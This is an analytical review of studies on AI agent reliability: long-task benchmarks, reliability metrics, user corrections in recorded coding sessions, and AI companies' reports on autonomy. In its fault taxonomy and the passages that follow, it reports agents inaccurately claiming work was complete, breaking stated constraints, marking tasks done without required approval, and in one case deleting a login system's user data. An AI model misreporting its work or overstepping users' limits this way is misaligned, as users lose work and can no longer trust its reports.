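Software scores fell by half, while document scores hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues point out that an agent may need only a few tool calls for a document task that takes a person an hour. Across all subjects, full success on one attempt averaged 76%, 60%, 51% and 52% in the four groups, so it did not fall between the last two.

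Despite the paper's title, its tables report pass@1 rather than the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeeded. They therefore show how capability changes with task length but provide little evidence about consistency.

Khanal and colleagues argue that scores on short tasks are a poor guide to which model is best on long ones. In their clearest example, Qwen3 30B scored 76% on the shortest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B scored 75%, but on the longest tasks they scored 34% and 55%.

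Their other examples are weaker. They say GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth, but it led on the shortest tasks by only one point, well within the margin of error, and a second table in the paper ranks it fourth on those tasks too. They also say Llama 3.3 70B rose to third or fourth place, but in their own results it moved only from seventh to sixth. The same four models outperformed the other six on both the shortest and the longest tasks.

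The paper recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% to 93%, its rate on the shortest tasks. But the whole task succeeds only if every piece does. With four independent pieces at 93% each, that would happen only about 75% of the time, less than the 80% without splitting. Splitting helps if someone checks each piece and has the agent redo the failures. With one retry per piece, the whole task would succeed about 98% of the time.

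### Does high variance indicate a capable model?

Khanal and colleagues also divided the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. The ratio was 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the other six. They conclude that a high ratio is a sign of capability, and advise users to prefer models with both a high ratio and a high success rate on long tasks.

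The ratio adds almost no information beyond the success rates. A success-or-failure outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. Variance therefore rises when a model's success rate drops from 94% to 83%, because the rate moves closer to one half, and falls when the rate drops from 18% to 5%, because it moves closer to zero. The last column of this table uses only the two success rates.

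| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Published ratio | Ratio from p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

For all ten models, the calculated ratio lies within the published 95% interval. Users who follow the advice to prefer a high ratio could choose the wrong model. A model that succeeded 94% of the time on both shorter and longer tasks would be better than any of these, but its ratio would be 1, about the same as that of Llama 3.3 70B.

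### Meltdowns and memory

Khanal and colleagues use "meltdown" for the point at which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. To detect it automatically, they calculate the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. They report a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 and is higher than it was five steps earlier. By this test, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while most of the weaker models never did. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control.

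The test probably doesn't measure what the researchers intended. An agent that calls one tool over and over has an entropy of zero, so the test cannot detect the most obvious kind of loop. To exceed 1.711, an agent must use at least four different tools in the window. An agent working sensibly could do that by listing a folder, reading a file, running code tests and writing a correction. The table meant to compare the detector with human judgements is blank because the researchers left that comparison for later. The high rates for strong models may therefore only mean that those models use more kinds of tools.

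The second scaffold let the agent save notes, which the software then inserted into every prompt. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, no model earned more partial credit with notes than without them. Kimi K2.5 lost 0.14 and Mistral 24B lost 0.13, but the average loss was about 0.05. The paper counts six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but it classifies DeepSeek V3 differently from some other models that also lost 0.03.

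This is evidence against adding notes when the agent doesn't need them. The ordinary scaffold already gave the model the history of the run, so notes added little, and they used some of the 120,000 input tokens allowed per run. If a session is compacted, notes might preserve a rule that would otherwise be lost.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated runs under identical conditions test only one part of reliability as Rabanser and colleagues define it. They use twelve measures in four groups.

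| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats or tool names change, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident about successes than failures, and a score that combines the two |
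| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the breaches could do |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers made tool calls fail at random or reworded the instructions, with typing errors and abbreviations. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

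Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

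That comparison depends on the scales. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Predictability ranges much more widely, from 0.43 to 0.84, but it is not independent of accuracy. Its formula is

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's stated confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claimed to be 90% confident would score 0.33 if it succeeded on 17% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, without knowing any more about its own limits.

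Consistency scores are better evidence that reliability lags, since they range only from 0.69 to 0.84. But the measure of outcome consistency gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails, and the least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-highest score on it. A model's scores also vary between benchmarks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, while new models made small gains on τ-bench.

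Like Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 does much better on some tasks than on others. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. If the model had a 79.5% chance of success on every task, five runs of each would give an average consistency of only about 0.48. It must therefore nearly always complete most tasks and nearly always fail a few.

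If the agent could tell users which tasks it had probably failed, they could use this pattern to check only those. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying their failures. On the tracker's scale for this ability, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the most accurate agent scores 0.54 and the highest score is 0.75, so users still have to check work that the agent is confident about.

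On harder GAIA questions, which need more steps, some agents became more consistent because they failed almost every time, while others became less consistent. Costs became less predictable for most models, partly because several took many more actions on hard questions.

### Short and long software benchmarks

Comparing one model's scores on short and long software benchmarks may not reliably show the effect of length, because SWE-bench Verified, for years the usual short benchmark, has serious flaws. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

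The first fault makes scores too high and the second makes them too low, so a high score no longer shows how well a model would do on new problems of the same kind. A model may do worse on a longer benchmark because it had already seen some of the short problems. Princeton University found a similar leak in GAIA, where agents looked up answers in online copies of the benchmark. It has since blocked access to common sites that host these copies.

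Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. According to its announcement, *FrontierCode 2.0*, the benchmark grades a code change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. This is a higher standard than passing tests, because a change that works can still be badly organised or do more than anyone asked. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That score is not evidence that the model struggles with long tasks, because a strict maintainer could reject even a five-line change.

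New benchmarks also start with low scores because their makers look for tasks that current models fail. Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out because agents had mastered many of the older tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 34.4% of its tasks, but over 80% of τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 21.1% of the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks, but completed 51% of the SWE-Interact tasks when it had complete instructions. The tasks, scaffolds and grading all differ, so we can't tell how much of either gap comes from task length.

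A comparison that isolates length has to keep several other things the same:

- The model and the scaffold, including limits on steps and tokens. In *Odysseys*, doubling the step limit was enough to raise an agent's success rate greatly.
- The kind of work. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on retail tasks but only 8% on car insurance, although both kinds take between four and five actions on average.
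- The grading. Partial credit, automatic tests and a maintainer's judgement can each give the same piece of work a different score.
- The treatment of unfinished runs. In a trial run for *Beyond pass@1*, three models used up their daily allowance after the short tasks and before the long ones, which made their success rates look up to 15% too high.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) shows how grading can make long and short tasks hard to compare. A coding agent has to build a complete customer-service agent from a company's records, its existing code and conversations with a client. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 passed 23.9% of the simulated customer conversations, and one written by experts passed 82.2%. Building such an agent is a much longer job than serving one customer, but the score measures how well the finished agent works, so it isn't comparable with Opus 5's own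 success rate at customer service.

Another approach is to chain similar tasks. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents upgrade a software package through a series of releases, starting each upgrade from the code they produced in the previous one. The scaffold opens a new session for each upgrade, so mistakes persist in the code but not in the context. Such a chain would show how faults build up in a project, but not whether an agent gets worse during a session.

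*Beyond pass@1* comes closest to meeting the conditions, since it used the same models, scaffolds and subjects at every length, though its longer tasks may still be harder in other ways. Success rates fell on longer tasks, by amounts that depended heavily on the model. Those of DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 93–94% on the shortest tasks to 80–83% on the longest, while Qwen3 30B's fell by more than half.

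## Recorded coding sessions: how often users correct agents, and for what

Evidence of how often people have to correct an agent in their own work comes from recorded sessions, because benchmarks cannot measure it. Two research teams have each used language models to find and label the corrections in about 20,000 sessions, and one team counted seven times as many per session as the other.

### Pushback in SWE-chat

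Baumann and colleagues collected the SWE-chat dataset from public software projects whose developers chose to install a logging tool from Entire.io. When a developer commits code (adds it to the project's permanent history), the tool saves the agent's session log and records which committed lines the agent wrote. The September 2026 version covers almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users, with more than 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

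A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified each user message as pushback or not, using the preceding conversation as context. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of their messages and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This figure seems to count only questions asked through a special tool, so it may miss questions in ordinary replies.

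These rates changed little between January and September 2026, and pushback was about as common when the agent wrote all the code as when the user wrote some of it. Pushback varied more by topic. In work on visual interfaces, 74% of messages were pushback, perhaps because a user can see at a glance that a button is misplaced, while an agent working from the code cannot.

Some interruptions waste little work because the user redirects the agent before it has changed any code. This happened in about 15% of interruptions, when the agent had just finished a plan and asked to start carrying it out, an action that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

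The 46% figure is approximate. Baumann and colleagues tested the labelling model on 100 messages that two people had labelled, and it correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 83% of the time, but it would have cost much more because each label requires reading the whole conversation up to that point. With 21% of labels wrong, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% if every mistake were a false alarm, or as high as 67% if every mistake were a miss. The two kinds of mistake probably cancel out to some extent, but it isn't known how much.

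The labelling rules also count some messages as pushback when the user has only changed the instruction and the agent has done nothing wrong. For example, they treat "actually, let's do X instead" and "on second thought, skip the tests" as corrections. The share of messages that respond to an agent's mistake is therefore probably below 46%.

### What the work costs

Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. Users deleted about 30%, agents rewrote about 8%, often after pushback, and users rewrote the rest. In the first release of SWE-chat, from April 2026, the survival figure was 44.3%. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, so the newer figure comes from a different group of users.

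Baumann and colleagues also calculated what it took to produce 100 committed lines, but only for the 48% of sessions they could match clearly to a commit. The table gives medians for three ways of working.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of all sessions | Agent's lines that survived | Tokens per 100 lines | Cost per 100 lines | Time per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (99% or more) | 41% | 65.0% | 2.7 million | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes |
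| Agent and user | 34% | 55.9% | About a third as many | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes |
| User only | 25% | – | About half as many | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes |

Each line cost about three times as much when the agent wrote all the code as when the user wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues conclude that leaving all the code to the agent is inefficient and that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive.

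The table doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives the cost per committed line, whether the user or the agent wrote it. Lines that the user types need no tokens, so they lower the cost per line of a shared session. If a session cost $0.92 per 100 lines and the agent wrote half of them, the agent's own code cost $1.84 per 100 lines. The times also leave out work that the user did before or after the session, and any pause of more than two minutes. If a developer spends ten minutes reading the agent's changes before replying, those minutes aren't counted, although this checking is a large part of the effort of a correction.

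Counts of corrections miss the faults that users don't notice. Baumann and colleagues ran a program that looks for known security weaknesses on the code before and after each commit. It flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote the code, 0.15 when both wrote it and 0.12 when the user did. These are automatic warnings, and a third came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts, so they don't show how many serious weaknesses the agents left.

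### High ratings despite frequent pushback

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the success of each session from 0 to 100. It gave 87.5% of sessions a score of at least 50, and the mean score was 73. Two people who rated a sample of 100 sessions gave similar scores, with an average of 78.

This is compatible with a pushback rate of 46% because pushback is a share of messages, while the rating is for a whole session. The model is also instructed to weigh the ending heavily when it rates a session. A session in which the user objects three times and then gets what she wanted can have both a high pushback rate and a high score, since corrections are often how a session becomes successful.

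A score of 50 is also a low standard. Under the rating instructions, a session scoring 50 to 69 has left a significant part of the work incomplete or has a known defect. The agent has met the user's main goal only if the session scores 70 or higher. The 87.5% is therefore not the share of sessions in which the agent finished the job.

Another reason the ratings are probably too high is that the logging tool publishes a session only with a commit, so a session that the user gave up on entirely may never reach the dataset. The share of such sessions is unknown. Assuming each would score zero, Baumann and colleagues calculated that the mean rating would fall from 73 to 66 if they made up 10% of all sessions, and to 51 if they made up 30%.

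### What users object to

SWE-chat's labels show that users object, but not what went wrong. Tang and colleagues studied the faults in 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chats with coding agents to files, which some developers publish with their projects. The other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat.

GPT-5.4 read each whole session and recorded every breakdown the developer had objected to, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked its 29,896 records and discarded almost half, leaving 16,118 episodes. Some of the discarded records described behaviour the developer had not complained about. Others depended on facts missing from the log, such as whether the agent had really edited a file. Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

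The next table shows the percentage of episodes that involved each of the seven kinds of fault Tang and colleagues found. Each column adds up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes involve more than one kind. "Editor" means an assistant built into a program for writing code, such as Cursor, and "terminal" means an agent that runs from the command line, such as Claude Code.

| Fault | All | Editor | Terminal | Example |
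|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a stated constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Turns a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreads what the user wants | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | Adds endless scrolling when the user expected separate pages |
| Reports its work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Says a feature is complete, but it fails on first use |
| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Adds a test that expects the wrong answer |
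| Misdiagnoses the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Says the files with the errors don't exist in the project |
| Does more than the user asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Changes the slide format when asked why one slide is landscape |
| Runs a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | Uses syntax that the user's command line doesn't accept |

Users objected to broken constraints more than twice as often as to faulty code. They often fix small coding errors without mentioning them, though, so this doesn't mean agents are better at programming than at following instructions.

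Many of the broken constraints concern how the agent works. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the user had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the user had required. The theatre developer's rule against new packages is the same kind of constraint.

Inaccurate reports make the other faults more harmful. If an agent says all ten parts of a task are complete, the user may not discover the missing one until she tries to use it. In 28% of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken a constraint, for example when it said it had met a condition that it had not.

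In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust for the user. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to undo. In 11 episodes, the damage was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent repeatedly changed an online login system's settings in ways that deleted and rebuilt its list of users, and the developer reported that earlier user data was gone. The labelling model's severity ratings matched those of experts only 64% of the time, so the boundary between wasted effort and minor damage is uncertain, but serious damage was clearly rare.

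### How much of this is instruction drift?

Tang and colleagues also labelled the cause of each episode. They attributed 36.5% to a failure to follow a clear instruction, 15.4% to a vague request, 11.1% to acting before looking at the project, 9.5% to doing too much, 4.3% to lost context and 2.4% to the agent's default habits overriding a stated preference. They could not determine the cause of 26.9%.

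The label closest to instruction drift is "lost context". It applies when the agent's output conflicts with something the user and agent had clearly established earlier in the conversation, whether or not the agent had forgotten it. In principle, it covers every case of drift, but some cases were probably labeled as failures to follow a clear instruction instead.

The labelling model received only a short description of each episode and a few quotations. For example, a record that quoted the theatre developer's package rule, the breach and her complaint would not show that the agent had obeyed the rule at first.

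If every episode in both categories were drift, drift would account for about 41% of episodes, and some of the undetermined ones could be drift too. The true share could therefore be almost anywhere from a few per cent to a large minority. The labels are also uncertain, since the two human experts agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample of episodes, and the model matched their final decision in 72%.

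Comparing terminal and editor sessions doesn't settle the question either. Terminal sessions include many more very long ones, which should produce more drift. Agents failed to follow clear instructions in 48.5% of terminal episodes, compared with 30.0% of editor episodes, but lost context accounted for just over 4% in both. Either the longer sessions did not produce much drift, or most of the drift was counted as failure to follow clear instructions.

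Compaction can explain only a small share of corrections in ordinary use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed technical records from 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent. Compaction occurred in only 7.8% of them, so it could not have removed any rules in the rest. But the sessions with compaction accounted for 44% of the text the models processed, so people who give agents long tasks will encounter it much more often.

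Neither team has measured drift, which would require comparing how often agents broke lasting instructions early and late in the full sessions.

### Who corrects the fault

Only 1,504 (9.33%) of Tang and colleagues' episodes have a resolution recorded in the log. The agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91.5% of those, the user took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%.

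The labelling model counted an episode as resolved only if the conversation showed it, but users who get a working result usually just make their next request. The low share of visible resolutions therefore doesn't mean the other faults remained.

The 91.5% is also weak evidence that agents need people to find their mistakes, because an episode enters the dataset only if the user objects. The dataset therefore misses most self-corrections, such as when an agent runs the tests, notices an error and fixes it before its turn ends. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, agents did correct about a fifth of their malformed commands themselves, probably because the command line reports such errors immediately.

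Repairs that users made themselves are also largely missing, because Tang and colleagues could count one only if the user mentioned it in a message. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), an interview study, reports that developers make a repair themselves when the change is simple, when it is faster to make it directly, or when they expect more prompting to fail. Small faults and persistent ones are therefore both likely to disappear from the logs early.

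### Terminal and editor sessions

There were 0.132 episodes per message in sessions with editor assistants, compared with 0.051 in sessions with terminal agents. The difference per session is much smaller because terminal sessions contained more messages. The percentages in the table of faults imply that about 65% of episodes came from editor sessions, which works out at 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per terminal session.

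When agents' faults did damage, it reached further in terminal sessions than in editors. The agent affected other parts of the project in 31% of damaging episodes in the terminal, for example by committing work to the wrong place, compared with 13% in editors. Damage extended outside the project, such as to a live website or an online service, in 8% of damaging episodes in the terminal and 2% in editors.

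People also use terminal and editor tools for different jobs and with different models, so these figures do not show that working in a terminal causes agents to break rules. Tang and colleagues checked whether the difference was simply due to combining two datasets, but within the SpecStory sessions alone, broken constraints still made up 45% of episodes in the terminal and 32% in editors.

### The next session, and the trend over time

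Faults often recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any.

One explanation is that an unsolved problem carries over into the next session. This probably happens with some faults, since a wrong setting keeps causing errors until someone fixes it. Malformed commands were about four times as likely as usual when the previous session also had them.

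But the overall pattern could arise without any carry-over if some projects are more troublesome than others. Suppose half of all projects have an episode in 62% of their sessions, the other half have one in 20%, and no session affects the next. A session with an episode is then more likely to come from a troublesome project, so the chance of an episode in the next session is 52% after a session with one and 34% after a session without. These are the same as the observed figures. A mixture of easy and hard tasks distorts METR's success curves in a similar way.

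The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted trend was a drop of about 0.00026 per day, or 0.12 over the whole period, which is large compared with the averages of 0.132 and 0.051. Better agents may be the main reason. But terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, also became more common, so the average would have fallen even if neither kind of tool had improved.

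Broken constraints and inaccurate reports also rose as a share of episodes, while misdiagnosis, unrequested work and faulty code fell. The share of broken constraints rose within both editor and terminal sessions. The trend for inaccurate reports is not statistically significant within either type of session, so their overall rise may just reflect the move to terminals, where they are more common.

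Broken constraints can make up a growing share of problems even if agents break them no more often than before, as long as the agents write better code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may improve agents' code without making them better at obeying constraints, because a program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the agent respected a preference or reported honestly. Their data fit this explanation but can't be used to test it, since the logs don't show how companies trained the models.

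### Whose sessions these are

Everyone in these datasets chose to publish their sessions, and their work is not typical of professional programming. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the projects behind 11,579 editor sessions from SpecStory, which also supplied most of the sessions in the study of faults. Two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and the typical one had 15 commits over four days. SWE-chat has a different bias, because about 16% of its sessions come from the project in which Entire.io develops its own software, including the logging tool.

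This could push the results either way. Agents may do worse on a company's old and poorly documented code than on a new personal project, but they may do better with professional developers, who know what to ask for.

The Copilot records are a partial check on the SWE-chat figures because they don't depend on users publishing their logs. They cover users across the United States during one week in June 2026. The median session had three user messages, the mean was 6.1, and one session in ten had 15 or more. SWE-chat sessions average 12.7 messages, about twice as many, so people who publish their logs seem to have unusually long sessions. Liu and colleagues did not collect message text, so their records can't be used to count corrections.

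### How many correction cycles does a session need?

Neither team counted correction cycles, but their figures allow some estimates. SWE-chat has about 229,000 messages in 18,000 sessions, and 45.7% of messages are pushback:

229,000 / 18,000 ≈ 12.7 messages per session

12.7 × 0.457 ≈ 5.8 pushback messages per session

Most pushback messages lead the agent to try again, which suggests a mean of nearly six correction cycles per session, assuming the rate for Claude Code also holds for the other agents in the dataset.

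A typical session has far fewer correction cycles than the mean, because a minority of very long sessions raises the mean. In Tang and colleagues' data, the median session had three messages for editor assistants, five for Claude Code and one for Codex. The opening message cannot be pushback, so if the 45.7% includes opening messages, about half of all later messages must be pushback (5.8 / 11.7). At that rate, a five-message session would have about two correction cycles and a three-message session would have one. The median Codex session would have none, because its only message is the opening one.

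The validated episodes give a lower figure still:

16,118 / 20,574 ≈ 0.78 episodes per session

The figures for consecutive sessions imply that about 41% of sessions have at least one episode. An episode occurs in 52% of sessions that follow a session with one and in 34% of the rest, so the overall share s satisfies s = 0.52s + 0.34(1 − s). Sessions with episodes therefore average about 1.9 each.

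| Estimate | Per session |
|---|---|
| Pushback messages, mean in SWE-chat | 5.8 |
| Pushback messages, session of five messages | 2.0 |
| Pushback messages, session of three messages | 1.0 |
| Validated episodes, mean in Tang and colleagues' data | 0.78 |

Different samples explain only part of the gap between 5.8 and 0.78. According to Baumann and colleagues, the first release of SWE-chat had about 10.5 messages per session and a pushback rate of 41%, which gives 4.3 pushback messages per session. Those sessions make up 69% of the terminal sessions in Tang and colleagues' study, where the average was about 0.68 episodes. The two results differ by a factor of about six even though they come largely from the same conversations.

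Most of that difference must come from what the two studies counted. If a user complains four times before the agent fixes a bug, SWE-chat records four pushback messages, while Tang and colleagues would normally record one episode. Tang and colleagues also told their model to leave out anything doubtful and include only faults that seriously held up the user's work, so a quick "make it a bit darker" could count as pushback without being an episode. Their second pass then removed almost half of the remaining records. Without it, the average would have been 1.45 per session.

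The pushback figures are closer to the number of correction cycles, though they are probably too high because they include users changing their minds. The episodes are a better guide to how many separate problems a user meets. A reasonable estimate is one or two cycles for a typical short session, but the long sessions that matter most here can easily involve six or more.

Because of the overlap, the two studies are not independent evidence. If developers who use Entire.io are unusually demanding, that affects both.

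### Corrections per finished task

Users mostly want to know how many corrections a finished task takes, and corrections per session are a poor measure of that. *Programming by Chat* reports that developers often start a new session to give the agent a fresh context while continuing the same task. If a task is spread over three sessions with two corrections each, it takes six corrections, but the average per session is only two. A long session can also contain several tasks, as the theatre developer's does.

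No study seems to have counted correction cycles per finished task across many real users. Some studies come close by looking at pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 475 of them, or 84%, compared with 91% of an equal number written by people. Maintainers accepted 55% of the 475 unchanged, and the rest had a median of two further commits.

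A finished change therefore usually had no recorded revisions after submission. But the developer may have corrected the agent many times during the session before submitting it, and this method doesn't capture those corrections. A commit also isn't the same as a correction cycle, because one complaint can lead to several commits, and the developer may have written some of them without the agent.

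Code from agents also seems to go through slightly more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than code written by people.

Some faults are found only after the task seems finished. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 4,505 accepted pull requests from agents for 30 days. Of these, 22.9% were followed by a change that might have been a repair, but the researchers could confirm a repair for only 4.5%. In a comparison with human pull requests, 3.7% of those from agents had a confirmed repair, compared with 2.3% of those from humans. The odds were 1.62 times as high for agents, but the absolute difference was small, so late repairs add little to the number of corrections per task.

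*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the strongest agents needed an average of about three turns per task with simulated users.

The most complete record from real work is *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026), which reconstructs how one developer built a single piece of software with agents over about ten weeks, in 18 sessions and roughly 65 hours of active work. Of 317 user messages, 57 (18%) corrected the agent. The user had made the mistake in only three cases. The project produced 151 commits and 20 published versions, or about one correction for every 2.6 commits and 2.9 corrections per version.

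The correction rate of 18% is much lower than SWE-chat's 46%, although a separate label, for messages that mainly asked for a fix, applied to 34%. The rates may differ because the two studies distinguish corrections from ordinary requests differently. The developer had to correct the agent about once every 68 minutes.

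## What AI companies report from their own agents' use

Companies that make agents can study sessions that aren't in public datasets, including those of their own staff. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published figures from such sessions. Their records cover long professional tasks much better than the public logs do, but each company chose its own measures and has an interest in looking good.

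### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose over the period. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

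OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the success rates too low. If successes often go unmentioned at OpenAI, as they do in public logs, many of the excluded tasks were successes. If 20 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and the agent succeeded on 40% of the other 80 (32 tasks), the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 52%.

In November, OpenAI reported a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

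Someone willing to step in can therefore expect more finished tasks than the November figures suggest. If more than half of the successes on the longer tasks involved help, an unaided rate of 13% in March would imply a total success rate above 26%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its methods between the two reports.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

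These differences make the trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. At the rates above, an agent would succeed on 52% of its tasks if half were monitoring and half were writing code for running models. Raising the share of monitoring to four-fifths would increase its success rate to 68% without any improvement in the agent. Monitoring and technical help, which have the highest success rates, were among the uses that had grown most since January, according to the September report. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, which would hide some of the improvement.

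Interventions may also become rarer because people are watching less. By October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at busy times, which makes it hard to follow each one closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier counted such a task as a success before anyone found the mistakes, the unaided rate is too high.

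An agent can evidently be very useful even to people who often have to correct it. In a small survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Google's code changes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that agents were automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved. According to a Russian report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of pull requests that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. In the remaining roughly 88% in September, a person still had to steer the agent or contribute to the change.

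The 88% is the share of changes that were not fully delegated, not a failure rate. It presumably includes changes in which an engineer wrote a few lines because that was quicker than explaining them. The other 12% also involved human work, since a person reviews every change before release.

Google's figures also show why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of autonomy. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. At Google, AI wrote a similar share, but humans were still involved in nearly nine out of ten changes.

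Google also published its agents' success rates by task length. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam infers from these rates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The figures cover only one period, so they cannot show whether the agents are improving.

An agent can work alone for hours and still leave people a lot to check. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) left an agent unattended for 11 hours to look for ways to speed up one of Google's software projects. Engineers then had to judge all six of its optimisations, accepting two and rejecting four. The two they kept cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions. The run was a demonstration for the model's launch, so it may have gone better than most.

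### Anthropic's users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

This growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have learned to trust the agent with more. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and contrasts the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But it acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is how long a task takes a person. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour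 task in about 43 minutes.

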